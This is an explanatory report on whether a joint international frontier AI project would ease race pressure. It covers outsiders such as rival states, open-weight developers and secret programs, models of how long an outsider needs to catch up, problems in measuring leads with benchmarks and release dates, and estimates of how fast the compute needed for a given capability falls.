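# Race pressure on a joint AI project from countries, companies and secret programs outside it

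## What a joint frontier AI project is and when it would end the race

A joint frontier AI project is a single effort in which several countries build their most advanced AI systems together and agree not to train such systems anywhere else. Its attractions include shared costs and a check on any one country's power, but much of its appeal is the hope that countries and companies now racing one another could be careful once they merged. Whether they could depends on who stays out. An outsider is anyone who advances AI outside the project's rules, whether a state that never joined, a company, a developer that gives its models away, or a secret program inside a member state. Residual race pressure is the reason to hurry that members would still have if outsiders could catch up with the project or overtake it.

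### Frontier training, compute and open weights

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. Developers train such a system by using software to adjust the billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model does well on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks. This takes months and a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2×10^25, 10,000 times more, and thought another factor of 10,000 possible by 2030.

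Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for example, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. H100-equivalents can also be used to estimate how long a training run would take. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 300,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10^27 FLOP.

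After training, a company can keep the file containing a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies.

### The main designs and who they leave out

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. China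 would not be a founder because the United States would presumably refuse. Taiwan would not be one either, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join. Both China and Taiwan could buy in later.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and so could settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. (The founders together hold 67%, which just clears the bar.)

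Forethought's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is looser and would let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and overseers could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that stayed under the threshold and attacked nobody would count as "in good standing" and receive a share of the benefits. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

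The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at the crucial moments. It would therefore go faster early on so that it could be more cautious later. Forethought openly accepts that trade-off, though a footnote records growing doubts about whether an international project is desirable at all.

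Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, expand as the pilot succeeded, and absorb the remaining frontier projects. It would deliberately exclude adversaries until its last phase, when it would seek agreements with them. A companion treaty would deny advanced chips to any state without a certified regime for regulating frontier AI.

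A global project under the United Nations would leave out the fewest countries. Forethought acknowledges that it would be more legitimate than a coalition and more likely to include China, but rejects it as less feasible, more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and more generous to authoritarian governments. The choice between a coalition and a global project therefore depends partly on how large a rival outside the project its members are willing to accept.

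*AI 2040: Plan A* superficially resembles a joint project but is a different kind of arrangement. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is practical because only a few firms design them and a few factories make them. They also trace the chips already in use, and the plan's forecasters expect them to find 98.5%. They then move all these chips into licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors and monitoring equipment can check what the other is doing.

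Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Other countries join later as observers with little or no vote.

Plan A is joint regulation and contains no joint project. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its aim as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained that each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else could verify the result. Forethought would calm the race by winning it and holding at least a short monopoly on AGI, because a monopolist has room to pause. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly would be terrible. He wants laggards to catch up with the frontier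 while it moves slowly, which would leave the race close to a tie. His team put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

The remaining option is a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that no one build superintelligence until it can be done safely. Like a joint project, a halt would need a way to deal with anyone who refuses to sign.

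### The argument that merging ends the race

The reasoning behind a joint project, so far as it concerns speed, runs like this:

1. Developers that fear being overtaken hurry, and cut safety work to do so.
2. Rivals that merge into one project stop fearing one another.
3. Nobody outside the project can reach the frontier in time to matter.
4. So the project can go as slowly as safety requires.

If the third premise fails, merging still helps, but the relief is partial.

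More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that supports premise 1. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. This is good evidence that people inside the race feel the pressure, but it does not measure how much safety work they drop because of it.

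Kokotajlo explains why close rivals can make a developer less cautious. Some precautions take time as well as money, because a developer may have to halt a training run, reassess it and restart with a different design, perhaps several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that a few months' delay would be enough, and a developer with a rival two months behind can hardly delay even that long without losing its lead. Formal models of races, discussed later, describe how steeply caution falls as rivals get closer.

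Forethought's own safeguards show why premise 2 is less safe than it looks. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and split them, so that using them required two thirds of the founders. Both safeguards are meant to prevent the United States from seizing everything once AGI exists. Partners who need such safeguards still fear one another. Managing that fear may be enough, but that depends on whether the safeguards work.

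The argument depends most on premise 3, and if that premise fails, the rest of the argument fails with it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that China and the NATO states sign but some weaker states refuse. Treaty law lets a party withdraw, in narrow conditions, when circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. An outsider that gets close can therefore hurry the merged project or break it up, and if the members leave to race on their own, premise 2 fails too.

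"In time to matter" also needs a measure, and the natural one is catch-up time, the number of months the project could stop advancing before an outsider caught up.

### Which premise each outsider attacks

Premise 3 fails if a rival great power is outside the project, since that power has its own chips, researchers and money. China is the obvious example for any Western coalition, and Forethought lists racing or conflict with China among the possible downsides of preferring a coalition to a UN project. Merging the Western developers would then replace a race among companies with a race between blocs, and premise 1 would apply to the blocs.

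Mid-sized and sanctioned states threaten the same premise, but mostly later, once they can afford frontier AI. Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He conceded that the whole approach would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centers unnecessary. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and agreements that do not rest on trust become impossible.

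Open-weight developers can undermine premise 3 without overtaking anyone, because each release moves every other outsider forward at once. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's chief reason for keeping frontier weights closed, which is that a covert project could start from the published model. The plan's default forecast puts only two months between AI that outperforms top experts and superintelligence, so a covert project that started from a good enough model could already be most of the way to superintelligence.

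A company or research team that moves abroad undermines premise 2 first, because it is one of the rivals the merger was supposed to absorb, and it takes its knowledge with it. It then becomes a threat to premise 3. Forethought's draft applies the training limits to member countries, so whether they cover a developer depends on where it is based.

A member's secret program also undermines premise 2, because the merger is then partly fake and every honest member has reason to suspect the others. In Plan A, a member could run such a program only on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to trace. The forecasters calculate that a program on those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the plan's timetable uses that as one of its deadlines. A secret program in a state that never joined threatens premise 3 as any other outside program does, but with less warning.

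### Outsiders that are close and outsiders that people fear are close

The argument has a gap because premise 1 is about what developers fear, not what outsiders can actually do. Even if an outsider were years behind, the project would still rush if its members believed the outsider was close. To support the conclusion, premise 3 needs an addition: nobody outside can reach the frontier in time, *and the members have good reason to believe it*.

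The danger of a unilateral American slowdown may be much smaller than people fear. In Plan A's scenario, analysts keep insisting that China would turn any such slowdown into a dangerous advantage, and this belief is enough to rule it out. Yet Kokotajlo himself thinks that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Both could be right, because a lead measured while the United States is still advancing doesn't show how quickly China would close it if the United States stopped.

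The opposite error, failing to suspect a hidden program that exists, is worse. The program then puts no pressure on the project, which proceeds at a careful pace that is too slow to stay ahead of it.

The two kinds of closeness also call for different remedies. If a rival really is close, the project has to slow it down, let it join or speed up itself. If the members only imagine that a rival is close, better information will correct them, provided they trust it. Mutual inspection is largely meant to provide that information. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms control deal, under which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead.

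### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. It is unclear whether the November round took place. Also in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). These measures would regulate frontier AI but would not be a step toward building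 it jointly.

The nearest thing to an actual joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on December 2, 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission, and that it will pool public computing capacity and private investment in one laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the lab will be non-profit, with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding will be over €1 billion and that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027.

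That is a small fraction of the hundreds of billions that Belfield expected a frontier run to need by 2030. EFAI is also meant to work on frontier models so that Europe relies less on American and Chinese providers, which is a reason to enter the race rather than a way to end it. Germany and the Netherlands are on Forethought's list of founders for a project led by the United States. Forethought also anticipated that allies might threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", as European countries once built Airbus to compete with Boeing, to bargain their way into an American project. If the United States ever started one, EFAI would begin outside it and could bargain for membership.

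## Measuring the lead and the time an outsider needs to catch up

A six-month lead means that the nearest outsider is now where the project was six months ago. It describes past progress and doesn't predict how long the outsider will need to catch up. For the same six-month lead, catching up can take four months or more than a year, depending on how the outsider makes its progress.

### From a capability gap to a number of months

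A capability gap is a distance on some scale of ability, such as Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scores 144.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model at the time, scores 154.0, so the gap was 9.4 points. The lead is the time between when an American model first matched V3.2's score and when V3.2 was released. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025, so the lead was about seven and a half months.

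Even this small calculation is uncertain. The confidence interval for V3.2's score runs from about 141 to 147. At the bottom of that range, V3.2 was no better than o3-mini from January 2025, and at the top it was almost as good as Grok 4 from July, so the lead could have been anywhere from under five months to ten or more. The number of months each point represents also changes. In Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, eight points came to only about four months.

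The lead is the time the leader took to cross the capability gap between the outsider and itself, and the outsider may need more or less time to cross it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) calls the lead the backward-looking gap and the outsider's catch-up time the forward-looking gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored nine points higher on that index. Closed developers gained those nine points in 3.4 months, but GLM's developer may need more or less time.

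Policy claims are usually about the length of a lead. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The length of a lead doesn't by itself determine how long a pause it would allow.

### How long a halted project stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, answers it with a small model. An outsider's own research adds *a* points of capability a month. Diffusion, the progress it gains from knowledge produced at the frontier, closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G points, the outsider's speed is

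a + dG points a month.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. Own research goes on closing the same number of points, but diffusion closes fewer and fewer, because there is less left to copy. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d.

The outsider draws level when G reaches zero, which happens when e^(dt) = 1 + dG₀/a. The term dG₀/a is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt. Call it u, and take logarithms:

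catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d.

To compare this with the lead, suppose the outsider had been keeping pace until the halt. Both sides were then moving at a + dG₀ points a month, so the lead was G₀ / (a + dG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

As u approaches zero, this ratio approaches 1. With no diffusion, catch-up time equals the lead because the outsider continues at its old speed. The more the outsider had relied on diffusion, the higher the ratio, with no upper limit.

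With a gap of 100 points, a lead of six months and a u of 3.9, the outsider gains 16.7 points a month before the halt, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After the halt, its monthly gain falls from almost 16 points in the first month to fewer than four in the twelfth. It is still 31 points behind after six months and draws level at the end of the twelfth, so the safety margin is twice the six-month lead.

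Gan's figures for the lead and the catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies a u of 15.8, which means diffusion supplies about 94% of the outsider's progress. That share falls to 80% for a six-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

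The calculation also runs forwards. If diffusion supplies a share s of the outsider's progress, the formula simplifies to

catch-up time = lead × −ln(1 − s) / s.

This simple version keeps the outsider's own research at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and as AI gets better at helping with it. For an outsider that is six months behind and has been keeping pace, the two versions nearly agree:

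| Diffusion's share of the outsider's progress | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, Gan's full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 41% | 7.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 61% | 9.3 months | 9.1 months |
| 81% | 12.4 months | 12.0 months |

Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lead. In the full model, an outsider that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything, because it makes the same progress with more compute than the leader had at the time.

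The time an outsider needs to catch up can shrink even if the gap stays the same. Suppose both sides stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. An outsider that secretly resumed improving its AI on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7. Gan's model of treaty monitoring, which a later section describes, is based on this shrinking catch-up time.

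### Slowing down instead of stopping

A project may prefer to go slowly. If it advances at v points a month, the gap changes by v − a − dG a month and settles where those terms cancel out, at

G = (v − a) / d.

If v is at least as large as a, that resting point is zero or above and the outsider never overtakes. If v is smaller than a, the outsider eventually overtakes unless the project reaches its goal first. The project only has to match the outsider's *own* research speed to keep from being overtaken, because diffusion falls to zero as the two draw level. In the 100-point example, the project was moving at 16.7 points a month and the outsider's own research at 3.4, so the project could slow to about a fifth of its speed and never lose its lead.

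A project at the threshold would have no margin, though. The gap would shrink toward zero, and the time it could safely stop would shrink too. Half speed is safer but still reduces the lead. In the example, the gap settles at about 37 points, and catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under seven. If a project plans to stop completely at a dangerous moment, each earlier slowdown shortens the pause it can take then.

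In the full model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on making AI more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.86% without being overtaken, because the outsider's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so the leader can match the outsider's pace with less than 2% of its full-speed research compute. If the leader cut the share to 0.5%, the outsider would overtake it after about 20 months.

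The 0.86% figure is a poor basis for planning because it assumes that the outsider copies most of what it knows. An outsider that kept pace entirely through its own research would be running at about 71% of the leader's pace. By the same arithmetic, the leader would then have to keep about 25% of its compute on capability research, half of what it uses at full speed.

### What lengthens catch-up time

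Gan starts from a catch-up time of 12 months and changes one thing at a time in the full model. Catch-up time rises to 13.3 months if the outsider's research capacity grows half as fast, to 13.5 if its own research speed falls by a quarter, and to 14.9 if diffusion halves. Cuts to the outsider's research represent chip controls, and cuts to diffusion represent better protection of algorithms. Halving diffusion is a bigger change than slowing research by a quarter, and the model leaves out the cost and feasibility of both, so the results are not a ranking.

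For small cuts, each 1% off the outsider's own research adds about 1% of the lead to the catch-up time, and each 1% off diffusion adds about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With a four-month lead and the same catch-up time, the outsider depends heavily on copying, and a cut in diffusion adds twice as much time as an equal cut in research. With an eight-month lead, the cut in research adds twice as much.

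Gan's figures are for a change that takes effect when the leader halts. If the project protects its algorithms earlier, while still advancing at full speed, the outsider falls further behind before the pause begins. In the simple version of the model, halving diffusion on the day of the halt raises catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and halving it a year earlier raises it to about 21. Security work therefore adds the most catch-up time when it is done well before anyone needs to pause. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about the United States, whose AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. It says that slowing down while working urgently to improve security might end in a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

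### Which inputs are guesses

The algebra is sound, but its inputs are much weaker. The four-to-eight-month lead and the one-year catch-up time are both judgments by AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them that way. The six-month doubling time for compute and the square-root returns to research are also assumptions. The full model also describes a future period, between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that developers at full speed would get through it in 18 months.

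The 80% diffusion share was not measured but inferred by assuming a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time. Citing it as evidence that an outsider would need a year is therefore circular.

There is little independent evidence. *America First*, a commentary from mid-2026, discusses whether China's progress depends so much on American models that the United States could slow the whole field by itself. It calls the idea plausible but acknowledges that the support is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and it proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Without that measurement, a six-month lead could mean a catch-up time of six months or 12, and a cautious project would plan for six. If the outsider also has as much compute as the project, catching up would take less than six months.

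The real margin could be shorter than the model's for two more reasons. The model assumes that diffusion is gradual, but an outsider that stole the project's best weights would close the whole gap in a day. It also assumes that the outsider's compute grows on a fixed path, but a rival that saw the project halt might well spend more on it.

### Why benchmark lags mismeasure the lead

The lead is hard to measure, and the choice of test can change the estimate by a factor of four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models from two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

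CAISI uses a statistical fit to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The difference between the two determines the model's chance of success. A model's lag is the age of the American model with the same ability. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, and its figure deserves more trust than the developer's.

A test can't show how far apart two models are once both get nearly everything right. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%, but on CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The newsletter Interconnects says that the subjects developers care about change every 12 to 18 months, and that scores are a poor guide to usefulness while new kinds of training are spreading quickly. Google's Gemini 3, for example, scored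 very well on benchmarks but mattered little for AI agents.

A lead also differs from one skill to another. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. Its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that it had caught up, as scaling01 remarks, but it was behind in hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17, on average, of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5. On 41 software flaws it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. AI research itself is probably the skill that matters most for a joint project, since an outsider that is good at it will close the remaining gaps faster. An average over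 many subjects can miss an outsider's strength in AI research.

### Why release dates mismeasure it

All these comparisons use models that testers can access, but companies often keep their strongest models internal for a while. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, cite an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which the company planned to hold back for months. Some models never get an ordinary release date. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several from the first five months of 2026, including Claude Mythos, that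 went only to selected users.

Delays distort the lead only if they differ between the two sides. In months,

real lead = public lead + the project's delay − the outsider's delay.

If American developers hold their models back for three months before release and Chinese developers for one, release dates understate the American lead by two months. A secret program releases nothing, so its delay has no limit, and it could be as advanced as the project while every public index ranked it far behind or didn't list it.

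Outside testers can correct for this only if developers give them access to unreleased models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that this access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. A joint project could at least remove its own delay from the calculation by running the same private tests on each of its members' internal models on the day training ends, but it could not do that for outsiders' models.

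Suppose the public lead is seven months, the project holds its models back for three months, and the outsider holds its own back for between zero and six. The real lead is then between four and ten months. If diffusion supplies 80% of the outsider's progress, catch-up time is about twice the lead, or eight to 20 months. A project that doubled the public lead and planned a 14-month pause could be overtaken in the eighth month.

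## Estimating how fast catching up gets cheaper

OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, anyone can train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) roughly divides that 600-fold saving into four factors: chips that do 6 times as much work per dollar, learning algorithms that are 5 times as efficient, programming that gets 2.5 times as much out of the hardware, and better training data, which accounts for the remaining factor of 8. Outsiders get much of this without doing any research of their own. An outsider whose budget never grows will therefore eventually be able to afford a capability that only a joint project can afford today. How soon depends mainly on how fast the compute required for a fixed capability falls each year, which is poorly known.

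### Turning a yearly fall into a waiting time

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain that chip prices determine how many operations a training budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Algorithms improved at the same time, and the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

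For an outsider with a known number of chips, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a capability takes R FLOP with today's methods, the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, and the outsider can perform C FLOP a year. After t years the capability takes R/g^t, so one year of the outsider's computing is enough once

t = ln(R/C) / ln g.

An outsider with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilization performs about 1.3×10^26 FLOP a year. If a dangerous capability needs 10^28 FLOP today, a year of the outsider's compute is about one seventy-ninth of the requirement. The requirement would come within a year of its compute in about 4 years if it falls threefold a year, and in about 1.9 years if it falls tenfold.

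That is the date when a year-long training run becomes big enough, but the outsider still has to do the run. If it fixed its methods on the day the run began, its best plan at the threefold rate would be to wait and then train for about 11 months, finishing after 5.0 years. At the tenfold rate, it would train for about five months and finish after 2.7 years.

More spending and cheaper chips shorten the wait. If the outsider's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the denominator becomes ln g + ln h. If the budget stays constant and chip prices halve every two years, h is about 1.4 and the wait falls from 4 years to 3. If the budget also doubles every year, the wait falls to 2 years.

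Because the formula uses logarithms, miscounting the outsider's chips has a limited effect on the estimated date. At the threefold rate, an intelligence agency whose count was off by a factor of two would misjudge the date by about eight months. Uncertainty about the rate matters more, since the threefold and tenfold rates give dates two years apart.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Most forecasts started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected the size, amount of training text and error in predicting new text of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training text. They let "effective" size and "effective" data grow by a constant percentage each year, and attributed to algorithms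 any improvement that actual size and data couldn't explain. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and leaves out the later stages that teach models to reason and use tools.

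Estimates from 2025 that include some of those later stages are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on one capability scale, uses Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better software. Its main estimate is sixfold a year, but the result ranges from twofold to fiftyfold depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate the effect of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5-fold from the Llama and Qwen model families.

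Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls, which is closer to what a joint project needs to know. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, used a tenth of the compute and did better.

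The individual lines are very noisy, ranging from about twofold a year to nearly 30,000-fold. The steepest one starts with xAI's Grok 3, whose level Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute. That drop reflects how inefficiently Grok 3 used compute rather than a week of progress. Rohin Shah replied to Scher that newer models are also more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, Shah's forecast for the following year implied about a 13-fold fall on the same measure, and Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

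In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment instead of comparing past models. They trained combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. They expected a lower figure than earlier estimates because their models were too small to show some gains and they left out synthetic data (text written by other models).

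Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews most of this work. Together, the published ranges span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the statistics rely on the false assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and correcting for that could lower the growth rate by a factor of up to nine in one case. The paper's best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

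| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Range | Wait for the 10,000-chip outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 | 9.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 1.8–5.3 | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5-fold | – | 3.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | 6-fold | 2–50 | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2–50 | 1.9 years |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2–200 | 1.5 years |

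The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's figure includes what newer models learned from stronger ones, so it fits an outsider chasing a capability that the project already has and lets people use. If nobody has built the capability yet, there is no stronger model to learn from, and the slower figures fit better. A project that has to plan with one number should use tenfold, because it would lose its lead if it planned on threefold and was wrong, but only some speed if tenfold turned out to be too high.

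### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates describe an average developer, and a small program may do worse. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested produced a 7.9-fold gain, and the total stayed under 100-fold even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test.

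They found the missing gains when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

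The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, less than chips did. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with more compute.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the paper may understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues credit "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word, with a constant twofold gain, while other studies find sevenfold or twentyfold gains that grow with the size of the run.

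This should reassure a joint project less than the 88% suggests, because "small" in these experiments means tiny. The outsider with 10,000 chips performs almost 10,000 times as much computing in a year as that typical large run of 2023 used. It would therefore get nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues call large-scale, missing only improvements that help only in runs bigger than its own.

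Better data, by contrast, may favor small programs. Patel and Han attribute a 12-fold gain to better data and only a 3.7-fold gain to better model designs. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of the measured trend. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, since a large model has room to absorb mediocre text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their 88% figure leaves out this source of progress.

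Scale dependence matters more if everyone stops building bigger models. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower pace, the 10,000-chip outsider would wait 6.8 years, and a cap on training runs would last longer than its designers assume. MIRI, for instance, proposes capping runs at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is part of its case for restricting research too.

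Plan A has the opposite problem. It would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this can work, because bigger runs make scale-dependent improvements easy to notice. Today, for example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold.

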